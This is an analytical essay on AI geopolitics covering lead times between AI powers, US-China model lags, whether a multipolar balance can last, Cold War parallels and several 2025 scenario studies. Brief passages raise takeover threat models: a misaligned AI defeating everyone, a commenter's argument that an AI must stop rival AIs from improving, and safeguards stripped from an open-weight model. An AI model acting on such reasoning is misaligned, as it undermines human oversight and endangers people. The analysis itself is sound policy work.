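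If either side can attack, the follower needs AT + LT < DT to win, so the leader would have to be very slow to defend itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that letting both sides attack changes little. The follower will fear being hit while it prepares its attack, and the leader has little reason to choose defence, because a failed attack and a successful defence both end in a long standoff. That may be true of AIs trying to hack each other, but it's hard to believe of nuclear-armed states, because a leader that tried and failed to disarm its rival could lose its cities. For such states, the −1,000 in the example is more realistic than the 10.

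Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks. Suppose an AI knows that six months separate it from its rival but thinks each is equally likely to be ahead. An attack takes two months and a defence takes one. If the AI is ahead, its attack succeeds, because the rival's defence won't be ready for seven months (the six-month gap plus one month). If it is behind, its attack cannot succeed, and the rival may strike first and find it undefended. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making AIs less certain of their position. This only helps if the AIs, or the governments behind them, recognise how uncertain they are. It would be more dangerous for both governments to be wrongly sure they were ahead than for both to know the order.

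Adding more AIs makes total victory harder, since the leader has to defeat all of them. But if all followers take equally long to attack and to defend, the result depends on the nearest one, because a leader fast enough to beat a rival three months behind will also beat one a year behind. Distant followers matter if attacking several targets at once takes longer, or if their systems differ so much that each needs its own plan of attack.

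Takeoff time matters again once the two sides have different takeoffs. A leader that spends three months on safety work that its follower skips loses three months of its lead. The shape of takeoff can matter too, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge in discussing an example of Bostrom's. In the example, one project has a six-month lead in a year-long takeoff. Its AI takes nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the nine-month point. In the simple model this has no effect, because a completed defence works against any attacker. But the example is a serious warning if more capable attackers can break through defences that would stop weaker ones.

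The assumption about bargaining is the hardest to assess. Wars are destructive, so both sides could usually do better with a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take two reasons deals fail from the political scientist James Fearon: the parties hide what they know about their own strength, and they can't commit to keeping a promise. A follower that makes concessions can't be sure the leader won't attack anyway, particularly if the leader's odds of winning improve with time.

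Advice about secrecy depends on whether deals are possible. If they aren't, hiding capabilities makes a leader less confident and less likely to attack. If they are, hiding capabilities makes it harder to agree on terms, and openness may be safer. Governments have more ways to make promises credible than the AIs in the model do, but few of these have been tested against a temptation as large as permanent dominance.

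### How far behind are the followers?

The best public evidence on lags comes from comparing closed models, which are available only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first matched its score on an index of capabilities. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because a model's score doesn't change until its developer releases a better one. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

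Since the leading closed models are American and Kimi is Chinese, the 93 days can also serve as an estimate of the gap between the two countries. Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. *Kimi K3*, from the newsletter Interconnects, puts the gap, whether between open and closed models or between China and America, at perhaps three to five months, down from a debated six to nine. Epoch AI found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026.

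The lag is longer in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cyber index, scored as well as closed models had six or seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts two slightly older Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged one of them, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

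A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that China's released models trail America's by three to five months in general ability and four to seven months in hacking. These are benchmark lags, which compare the test scores of released models. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model uses a different lag, the time between the starts of two takeoffs, and benchmark lags can mislead about it in several ways.

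Release dates understate the American lead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* calls it "very, very likely" that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better internal models than their Chinese competitors. American companies often take months to release a finished model, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving their scores. If an American lab holds a model back for three months and a Chinese lab releases an equally capable one as soon as it is ready, a three-month gap between the releases means a real lag of six months.

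Test scores can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a test they have seen, deliberately or not. A rival's cyberattack would be more like a private test, because they would be less able to train for it in advance.

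A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, which means closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to about three. However, Mozilla's figures show the gap narrowing, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in under a year, which is a good reason not to extend short trends very far.

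The main uncertainty is how long an attack would take, and even a perfect measure of the lag between the leader and its rival would not resolve it. Suppose the lag is six months. A leader that could disable a rival's datacentres within weeks of takeoff would win. If disarming the rival instead required defences against nuclear retaliation that took three years to build, the leader would win only if the rival needed more than two and a half years to prepare a response. The dispute over whether the present gap is decisive is therefore mostly about what kind of attack would be needed, and benchmarks provide almost no evidence on that question.

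### What widens a lead, and what closes it

A leader pulls further ahead if its AI speeds up its own research more than the followers' AI speeds up theirs. The evidence that this has begun is mixed. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on internal company data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

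In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and an internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. DeepMind attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

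The two reports could both be right, since they concern different companies and progress on well-specified tasks may accelerate before broader progress does. Each depends on data controlled by the company it covers. METR's finding is stronger evidence because it is an outside assessment, but it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling ahead of its competitors, since it compares the company with its own past.

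If only the leader speeds up, measurements like Raschka's would understate how far behind the follower is, at the time when the gap matters most. Suppose a follower is three months behind a leader that suddenly doubles its pace, while the follower's pace stays the same. A year later, the leader has added two years' worth of progress at the old rate and the follower has added one, so the follower now needs 15 months to reach the leader's current level. A benchmark comparison would show a lag of only seven and a half months, because it counts back to when the leader was where the follower is now, and the leader covered that ground at double speed.

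If the follower speeds up equally, the lag shrinks to six weeks. Lags between released models haven't grown much. Epoch AI's estimate was around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and AISI's cyber estimate has fallen. So either the followers have accelerated too, or the leaders' extra progress is in models they haven't released. *GLM-5.3* adds a reason self-improvement might even favour followers. If AI needs data from users to improve itself, companies that release models quickly will collect that data sooner.

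One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters later quoted an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considered this the main reason the gap was narrowing, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it can't help a follower catch up with a system that the leader keeps to itself. A leader planning a bid for dominance would have strong reason to keep its system private, though it might give up a great deal of revenue.

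A rival that stole the weights of an unreleased model would cut its lag to the time needed to get the model running. It would still need enough chips to run many copies, and it would fall behind again unless it could do the research for the next model or steal that one too.

Published research helps followers more gradually. *Kimi K3* attributes the model's success to good work in known areas such as data, algorithms and architecture, as one would expect of a capable company that can learn from others' results. Leaders can slow this by publishing less, but they can't easily stop employees from changing jobs or competitors from guessing what worked.

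The most persistent difference between the United States and China may be in chips. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that as of May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in clusters of AI chips, and China had 15 percent. But the American share is split among competing companies. If five of them each held a fifth of it, a Chinese national project that pooled the whole country's chips would match any one of them. Pooling the American chips as well would restore the fivefold advantage. The United States has also been inconsistent about keeping chips from China. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

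Segal is more pessimistic about countries further behind. If training frontier models keeps requiring vast amounts of energy, chips and money, and AI starts to improve itself rapidly, middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union may never catch up. There could then still be only two serious contenders, even if the gap between them remained small.

### From better AI to national power

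A lead in AI is useful to a state only if the state can turn it into other advantages. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for explaining how AGI could strengthen or weaken the United States and China in world politics. The framework allows for losses as well as gains, so it treats who builds the best AI and who becomes more powerful as separate questions. There are several points at which the state with the best AI could fail to gain power from it.

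The state may not control the technology. Segal notes that private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The leading companies understand their systems better than the government does, and they may refuse some uses of them, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. China's policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces could make up for some of its lag. If America's models are four months ahead but its army takes a year longer to adopt them, China's army will have the better AI for eight months.

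Adoption by the wider economy is slow and uneven too. Segal reports that middle powers hope using AI well will matter at least as much as inventing it. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, all of this conversion is part of the attack and defence times. Long conversion times help the follower if the leader must transform its industry to attack, but help the leader if the follower must transform its own to defend itself.

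Economic growth is the easiest mechanism to quantify. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, suggests that once AI automates labour, growth could reach tens of percent a year, and that within a decade at most the leaders' economies would dwarf the rest. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early AGI lead that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

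Suppose two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent. Each year the first multiplies by 2.5 and the second by 2, so after ten years the ratio between them is

(2.5 ÷ 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3

The smaller economy has still grown about a thousandfold. At its own rate, it would need a little over three more years to reach the larger one's size.

The ratio between two economies' sizes depends on how long their growth rates differ. If two initially equal economies both grow by 150 percent a year but one starts three months later, the leader stays about 26 percent larger indefinitely. The same reasoning applies to Aschenbrenner's forecast. After a decade, an economy growing at 30 percent a year would be ten times larger than an initially equal one growing at 3 percent, but if the slower economy adopts the same technology after two years, the leader stays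 only about 1.6 times larger. A short lag in AI produces a decisive economic lead only if something prevents the follower from copying the leader's growth as well as its models, such as a shortage of chips or the leader buying up scarce resources first.

Even a ninefold advantage might not be militarily decisive. At market exchange rates, the American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons still deter the United States. A much larger economy would help a leader build missile defences and find submarines, and at growth rates like those in the example, it could build those defences on a scale no country has attempted. Until they worked reliably, the leader would still be unable to disarm its rival.

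## Can a balance among several AI powers last?

Some balance among AI powers survives as long as no leader can disarm its rivals. For a multipolar outcome, that balance must also survive every later advance in AI and in weapons. Sceptics doubt that any balance could, and expect a single power or coalition to dominate eventually, quite possibly within fifty years.

### The case for eventual unipolarity

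If no single power ever becomes dominant, a cold war among the great powers has to continue indefinitely, perhaps spreading into space. Throughout, either no power gets far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every power that does chooses not to. Sceptics find this future improbable, though not impossible, because a decisive victory in any year would end the balance.

A balance among AI powers could end in several ways. One side could win a war. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects a full-speed race between the United States and China to end this way. A misaligned AI could defeat everyone. The great powers could also create a common authority by treaty and give its AIs enough force to stop any member from backing out. This authority would hold a monopoly on military power, though countries might keep their own laws and taxes. Some wars would leave the balance in place,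 because the winner might be unwilling to impose permanent dominance, or Russia might still have its nuclear arsenal after an American victory over China. Sceptics think the balance would still end later in these cases.

Smaller countries could push the great powers in the same direction. As technology advances, more of them will be able to make terrible weapons, such as engineered pathogens. The great powers could try to defend against every possible attack, but that might require people to live in bunkers or carry protective nanomachines in their bodies. Voters would probably prefer to stop small countries from making such weapons. Doing so everywhere would take worldwide surveillance and a force nobody could resist, so the great powers might create something close to unipolarity without intending to.

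The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned whether unipolarity is as natural as it seems. He suspects that people expect it partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. One sentence is enough to describe a world government, but a description of a lasting balance has to cover alliances, trade, habits and many separate decisions. People may therefore expect unipolarity for a poor reason, but that doesn't show they are wrong.

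Ngo's *distributed vs centralized agents* offers a more substantial reason to take distributed systems seriously. Centralised agents are more efficient, but distributed ones, whose parts act with more autonomy, are more robust, meaning that they cope better with situations nobody predicted. Ngo admits that robustness is hard to define formally. Applied to states, the idea suggests that a unified power would do well if the terms of the contest stayed fixed, but that one bad decision at the centre could ruin all of it.

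In the comments, one reader replied that a single centre is a stable equilibrium but a group of rivals is not. The reader argued that once an AI can stop the others from improving, it has to do so even if it is friendly to humans, because an AI with different goals might otherwise overtake it. The objection depends on this fear of being overtaken, which is strongest when a short lead can become permanent.

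Rivals might also merge without a fight. Another reader pointed out that AIs with the same values have no reason to lie to each other, so a group of copies could coordinate well enough to outcompete everyone else. AIs with different values could bargain and all adopt a compromise. Ngo answered that shared values don't guarantee trust, since each AI may be unsure that the other's goals match its own and may prefer to keep its resources. Governments would have even more reason to doubt this, because each would have to judge its rival's AI from the outside.

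The sceptics' argument also assumes that unipolarity, once it arrives, is permanent. Let *b* be the yearly chance that a balance collapses into dominance by one power, and *u* the yearly chance that dominance breaks up into a new balance. In the long run, the share of time the world spends under one power is

*b* ÷ (*b* + *u*)

If both chances are one percent, the share is half. If only *u* changes, the share falls to a third when *u* is two percent and rises to 91 percent when *u* is 0.1 percent. Dominance has not been very durable so far. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, for example, lasted only four years. So the case for unipolarity depends on AI making dominance much harder to undo than before. That is plausible, since a ruler with obedient machines and enough surveillance could find a rival's secret weapons programme early, but the historical record gives this prediction little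 support.

### Three hundred states and seven

Defenders of multipolarity point out that balances among states have lasted a long time. Since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, no European state has permanently conquered the rest. Many species of plankton similarly coexist on the same few resources, although simple theory predicts that the best competitor should displace the others. One explanation is that conditions in the water change too often for any species to displace the rest. Constant change can therefore preserve a balance if it keeps shifting the advantage among competitors, but it undermines the balance if it keeps adding to the leader's advantage, as an intelligence explosion might.

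Europe's history looks less favourable to multipolarity if one counts its states. In 1648 the Holy Roman Empire contained about 300 of them. By one count, only about seven sovereign states occupy the same territory today, and almost all belong to the European Union and NATO. That is an average loss of about one percent a year over 378 years, but the losses came in bursts. Most of the small states disappeared in the Napoleonic era, and the German Confederation of 1815 had only about forty members. After 150 years of survival, a small state's rulers could easily have mistaken a long quiet period for safety.

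The number of states in the world has risen, mainly because empires broke up. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now. We can learn little about AI from this increase, because a balance of power depends on the few states strong enough to resist all the others. Sometimes only one such state has remained, as when Qin conquered its last rival in 221 BC and ended China's Warring States period. In Europe, by contrast, coalitions defeated Napoleon and later Hitler.

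The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), a study of whether multipolarity is bad for the United States, calls multipolarity by far the most common arrangement in history and argues that power is now spreading. It quotes the foreign-policy writer Mark Leonard, who calculates that the American and communist blocs produced 88 percent of world economic output in 1950 and that the same countries now produce 57 percent.

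AI may reverse the trend towards decentralised computing. *All Watched Over* (2026) observes that computers became smaller and more widely distributed after the 1970s, whereas AI systems are getting bigger and moving into ever larger datacentres, because more intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity. The essay calls this a bad sign for a decentralised future. The need for scale favours large actors over small ones, but it doesn't determine how many large actors there will be. If only two countries could afford the datacentres, AI would be highly concentrated, but there would still be two powers.

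### Russell's forecast

The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in "The Future of Mankind", an essay in *Unpopular Essays* (1950). He predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the twentieth century: human life would end, civilisation would revert to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would unite the world and hold all the major weapons of war. People often date the forecast to 1951 because *The Atlantic Monthly* ran "The Future of Man" that March, according to the Bertrand Russell Society's *Online Books and Articles*.

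Russell had been thinking along these lines since the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, when he expected another great war unless the world built a structure for peace, and considered whether world government might come by consent or through American force. Prominent Americans had similar ideas. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) quoted Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war, as writing that lasting peace depended on finding a way toward "the necessary government of the whole".

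None of Russell's three possibilities had come about by 2000. Instead, the world had gone through four decades of cold war, which ended when one side collapsed. Russell was arguably partly right, since the United States had no serious rival in 2000. But it could not safely have disarmed Russia, or even China, and its lead has shrunk a good deal since, so it never had a lasting decisive strategic advantage.

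How wrong Russell was depends on how much he allowed for unforeseeable events. If he meant that he was 90 percent sure, one failed prediction is not very surprising. If there was an even chance of nuclear war or world government by 2000, or about 1.4 percent a year, he could have been overconfident and still right to be alarmed.

### Why the Cold War stayed cold

Luck is the simplest explanation for the absence of nuclear war. The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in 1949. If the yearly risk of nuclear war was 1 percent from then until 2000, the chance of avoiding one for those 51 years was 60 percent. At 3 percent it was 21 percent, and at 5 percent only 7. Avoiding war for that long is good evidence against a very high yearly risk, but only weak evidence for a low risk over a moderate one. Someone who initially considered yearly risks of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent equally likely should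 now assign them probabilities of about 59, 37 and 4.5 percent.

If the world has avoided nuclear war mostly by luck, AI powers can't count on the same result. Bertrand Russell wrote in *The Last Essay*, near the end of his life, that the next serious war would almost certainly exterminate humanity, so people would have to choose conciliation repeatedly. He also asked whether anyone could rely on a rival to keep backing down.

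Deterrence is a more familiar explanation. In the 1950s Russell heard politicians on both sides talk as if they could win a nuclear war, and he expected one of them to act on it. Leaders later accepted that a first strike would bring devastating retaliation. Retaliation depended on each side having weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines. Deterrence would work as well between AI powers only if no AI could find the submarines, intercept the missiles or cut off the commanders who give the orders. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects might strengthen deterrence, but they would have to remain just as credible.

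Arms control may have helped to keep both sides vulnerable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences, so neither side could build a shield, strike first and shoot down the missiles fired in retaliation. If such treaties preserved the peace, AI powers would need to limit whatever could make one of them invulnerable, and to verify that everyone complied. But the United States left the treaty in 2002, and more than two decades later it still had no shield that could stop a large Russian attack. The technical difficulty of missile defence probably did more than the treaty to keep both sides vulnerable, although the treaty may have spared them an expensive competition.

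Another explanation is that weapons technology slowed down. Russell, born in 1872, had seen enormous technical change and expected feverish weapons development if the next world war was indecisive. Yet hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons in 2000, and no country could reliably intercept long-range missiles. Some people who expect unipolarity favour this explanation, because AI would probably end the slowdown and might prove Russell right.

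There are two good objections. First, economists usually date the general slowdown in technology to the 1970s, but the most dangerous years of the Cold War came earlier, when the superpowers were developing hydrogen bombs a thousand times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb and replacing bombers with missiles. Second, Russell's prediction of war didn't depend on new inventions. He thought that if the two sides let matters drift, an atomic war would follow once the Soviet Union had a considerable stock of bombs. It had thousands by the late 1960s, and no such war followed.

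The kind of technical change therefore seems to have mattered more than its speed. Bigger bombs and better-hidden missiles made retaliation more certain, while defence improved much less. AI could strengthen defence more than retaliation, or the reverse. A first strike would be more tempting if AI systems could track every submarine, and less tempting if they could protect communications from attack. Rapid progress is dangerous either way, because neither side can be sure which of these its rival will achieve first.

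UnHerd (2021), an online magazine, includes the Soviet collapse in a rather light-hearted list of reasons why Russell was wrong. The collapse came too late to explain the first forty years, but it was an outcome he left out. A power can drop out of a contest because of internal failures, without a war or a treaty. Governments that expect AI to transform their economies and politics should probably take this possibility seriously.

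### Two powers or many?

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how many great powers make for a stable world. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, argued that two are more stable than several because there are fewer opportunities for great powers to fight and fewer chances to misread one another. He was writing during the Cold War, when many people still remembered two world wars among several powers. Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued in 1964 that arms races are less likely to escalate to war when there are many powers.

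A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. The number of pairs among *n* powers is

*n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

Two powers form one pair that could go to war, and five form ten. If each pair has an independent one percent chance of war each year, the annual chance of at least one war is one percent with two powers and about 9.6 percent with five. For five powers to be safer than those two, the annual risk for each of their pairs would have to be below about 0.1 percent.

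There are some reasons to expect the risk for each pair to fall. A state with four rivals can't point all its weapons at one of them, so each rival has less reason to match every increase in that state's arsenal. The Stimson Center also cites Dale Copeland, who thinks great powers are warier of starting wars in a multipolar system because they may lose. Defensive coalitions make conquest harder too. No one knows whether these effects could reduce the risk for each pair by nine tenths.

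Historical evidence can't settle whether a multipolar or a bipolar order is more stable. Supporters of multipolarity point to the Congress of Vienna in 1815, which led to an understanding among the great powers that lasted for almost a century, but several of those powers fought one another in the Crimean War, and France and Prussia went to war in 1870. Supporters of bipolarity rely heavily on the Cold War, which included wars in Korea, Vietnam and Cambodia. Nuclear weapons also arrived in the same period, so the number of powers may have had little to do with the peace between the two superpowers. Waltz himself wrote in 1993 that nuclear weapons give a multipolar world back much of the simplicity of a bipolar one. Joseph Grieco sees little reason to think that the number of great powers affects the likelihood of war at all.

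Even a clear answer would be only partly relevant to AI, because "stability" in this debate usually means the absence of war. A balance can survive wars, as Europe's did for centuries, and it can end without one, as the Cold War balance did in 1991. If there were five powers, four would have to fall or submit before only one was left, whereas a balance between two can end with a single defeat. A world with many AI powers might therefore be more violent than one with two and still take longer to become unipolar. The United States and China are currently the only serious contenders, so either a Chinese collapse or a decisive American breakthrough could end the balance at once.

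### The arithmetic of durability

The same arithmetic applies to a balance that could end in war, an AI takeover, a collapse or a merger. With a constant yearly risk of breakdown *r*, the chance of lasting *n* years is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a balance has a one percent chance of failing each year, it has a 61 percent chance of lasting 50 years and a 37 percent chance of lasting 100, and it will almost certainly fail eventually.

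The result is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it is one percent a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that. The yearly risks then add up to

10 × (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …) = 20%

The chance that a balance lasts indefinitely is about e^−0.2, or 82 percent. Most of the danger comes early, so a balance that gets through its first few decades will probably last.

| Yearly risk of breakdown | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Lasts indefinitely |
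|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| Constant 3% | 22% | 5% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 3%, halving every decade | 56% | 55% | 55% |
| 1%, halving every decade, but never below 0.1% | 82% | 78% | 0 |
| 1%, doubling every decade | 4% | Almost 0 | 0 |

A balance that begins with a three percent risk and improves is more likely to last a century than one that stays at one percent, so steadily reducing the risk can be worth more than starting with a low one. A small risk that never goes away will eventually end any balance, but in the fifth row, which has such a risk, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is still about 32 percent.

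A balance among AI powers can be certain to fail eventually even if its yearly risk of failure keeps falling. To have any chance of lasting forever, the risk must fall fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite total. If the risk in year *n* is 10 percent divided by *n* + 9, it starts at one percent and halves by year 11, but the total grows without limit. Such a balance has a 78 percent chance of lasting a century and a 63 percent chance of lasting a millennium, but it will eventually fail.

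If new technology is what upsets a balance of power, the risk depends on how much technology changes rather than how many years pass. An intelligence explosion that packed ten years of progress into each calendar year would then turn a one percent yearly risk into almost ten percent, and the balance would have only even odds of lasting about seven years. This is the best argument for treating the Cold War as a poor guide to AI.

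Progress might slow again once AI approached physical limits, making a surprise breakthrough less likely. If five years at a ten percent annual risk of collapse were followed by a century at 0.1 percent, the balance would have a 53 percent chance of lasting all 105 years, with most of the danger in the first five. Slowing AI development during the dangerous period would help only if it cut the annual risk by enough to outweigh the added years. Governments could use the extra time, for instance, to make their weapons harder to disable or to find out what their rivals were building.

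### What would make the risk fall?

Better relations can reduce the risk more than any weapon. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, yet a war between them is now almost unthinkable, even though both remain independent and have armies. But they reconciled under American protection and while facing a common Soviet threat. The United States and China would have to reconcile without a stronger protector.

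Experience can also help a balance last. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 and set up a direct communications link the following year. AI powers would need similar ways to tell an accident from an attack, preferably before their first crisis. They would also have to keep using them under new leaders, who might not remember why their predecessors had been careful.

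Treaties could reduce the risk further if the parties could reliably verify compliance and punish violations. The strongest version, in which AIs enforce the treaty with armed force, might bring the risk of war close to zero, but it would be a unipolar arrangement. In a lasting multipolar balance, the powers would still be able to break their agreements and would have to keep choosing not to. Armed enforcement would also require the great powers to trust the enforcing AIs more than they had ever trusted one another.

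## How do the main scenario studies divide the possibilities?

Nobody can measure the yearly risk that a balance among AI powers will break down, so many researchers describe possible worlds without assigning them probabilities. Four sets of scenarios from 2025 overlap considerably but differ on how long the world could stay between catastrophe and a lasting order. Much of this difference comes from choices the researchers made before writing the scenarios.

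*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND, describes eight scenarios. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes five, each with two endings. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in March 2025 with about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota) reports the workshop's five scenarios. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four scenarios for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that considers extinction a likely result of the present course.

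### From combinations to stories

CFG began with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and kept nine that seemed important and largely independent of one another. Each became a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead of the rest. Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The researchers then removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or of little use to policymakers, and they explain four of these cuts. Two concern worlds where AI cannot greatly speed up its own research, and together they leave 5/8 of the combinations. The others leave 7/8 and 3/4:

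512 × 5/8 × 7/8 × 3/4 = 210

Getting from 210 to about ten was a matter of grouping similar worlds by judgement. Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts.

Two of the cuts removed possible intermediate trajectories. CFG dropped slow arms races, meaning those without AI-driven research, because it thought governments probably wouldn't treat AI as an urgent security matter without the rapid gains such research brings. It also dropped worlds where powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, because it considered them less relevant to policy rather than unlikely.

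Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three numbers of frontier actors (many, two or one). This gave 30 possible worlds for 2030, of which they kept five, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Most importantly, they left out the entire stage at which AI has reached human level but not superintelligence. They call this stage "highly transitory and unstable", since developers could run many copies of a human-level system at high speed and soon have something far more capable. Many of the outcomes between catastrophe and a stable balance would fall within this stage.

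RAND's grid is simpler, with two axes. One is whether a single actor or several lead the development of advanced AI. The other is who gains: the United States, its adversaries, neither, or nobody because development halts. Pavel and colleagues drafted scenarios from existing research, then revised them after discussing them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. They looked for the worlds with the largest consequences, not necessarily the most likely ones. They also warn that the axes are not fully independent. For example, cheaper training would increase the number of developers and make American dominance harder.

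Barnett and Scher started with strategies that governments already follow or that prominent writers recommend, rather than with a grid. They asked where each strategy would lead and what could go wrong.

### The worlds they describe

Three of the studies include a standoff between AI powers. In "Cold War 2", one of the RAND scenarios, the United States and China have roughly equal AI, which only states and large firms can afford to build. Each country tries to deny the other chips and research, and to tie third countries to its own systems. Disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea continue, and automated weapons increase the danger of an unintended war.

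Pavel and colleagues classify this rough parity as an outcome that empowers America's adversaries. They compare each country's power with what it had before advanced AI, and under parity the United States has lost its former edge. They considered a separate category in which both rivals gain on the rest of the world, but folded it into the categories for American and adversary gains.

In the Canadian version, "Hypercompetition", the rivals can control their superintelligences. In one variant, the United States and China each have a national project. In another, five private companies have one superintelligence each, and governments either leave them alone or have fallen under their influence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think two states might settle into a "stable duopoly", especially if their AIs gave them accurate advice about the benefits of peace, but they consider war a serious danger before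 any such balance forms. CFG at first assumed its Arms Race scenario would lead to acute conflict. Its outside experts thought states might avoid fighting directly, so the scenario now has two endings, "Hot War" and a long, polarised standoff called "Multipolar World".

Several scenarios have a clear leader. "The New '90s" begins with AI that is better at attack than defence, which persuades the American government to take direct control of its development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building advanced AI and several years behind in using it, and Washington decides who has access. In "Authoritarian Advantage", AI gives China's rulers better surveillance and more honest advice than they get from their officials, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads" has many developers, including Chinese ones, but restrictions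 on chips and quick adoption at home widen the American lead. The Canadian "Hyperpower" is more extreme, because the leader uses its superintelligence to hold competitors back, so no one else has one.

Agreements to stop AI development are less complete in these scenarios than their names suggest. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), a newsletter item about the eight scenarios, describes "The Corked Bottle" as a world that halts development. In the full scenario, an AI accident damages critical infrastructure and leads to a treaty with international monitoring of datacentres, but the United States and China both evade it and keep funding the work, so it is closer to a partial agreement with patchy verification. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a serious incident slows progress. Development continues under control in one ending, "Licensed Utopia", while competition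 starts again in "Unstable Pause".

In two scenarios, AI capability spreads widely. "The Wild Frontier" assumes that advanced AI is cheap to build and impossible to contain, so corporations, criminals and political radicals gain power at the expense of every state. In CFG's "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, and hackers use the altered model to overwhelm small companies and local governments. The United States, the European Union and China then pass similar laws against publishing the largest models.

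In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China sees a growing American lead and fears permanent decline. Pavel and colleagues compare China's position to Japan's before Pearl Harbor, and suggest that China might threaten force over Taiwan. They class the scenario as a halt to AI development, but that is right only if war, or control of chip factories and other key sites, would be enough to stop a rival's programme.

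At the slow end, "AI Stall" has almost no further progress by 2030. In "Precarious Precipice", AI outperforms people at many tasks but still lacks a few crucial abilities, and experts disagree about whether a sudden jump is coming. CFG's "Plateau" has progress levelling off by late 2026, but METR found it speeding up at Anthropic at that time, so the scenario's dates were wrong. Progress could still level off later.

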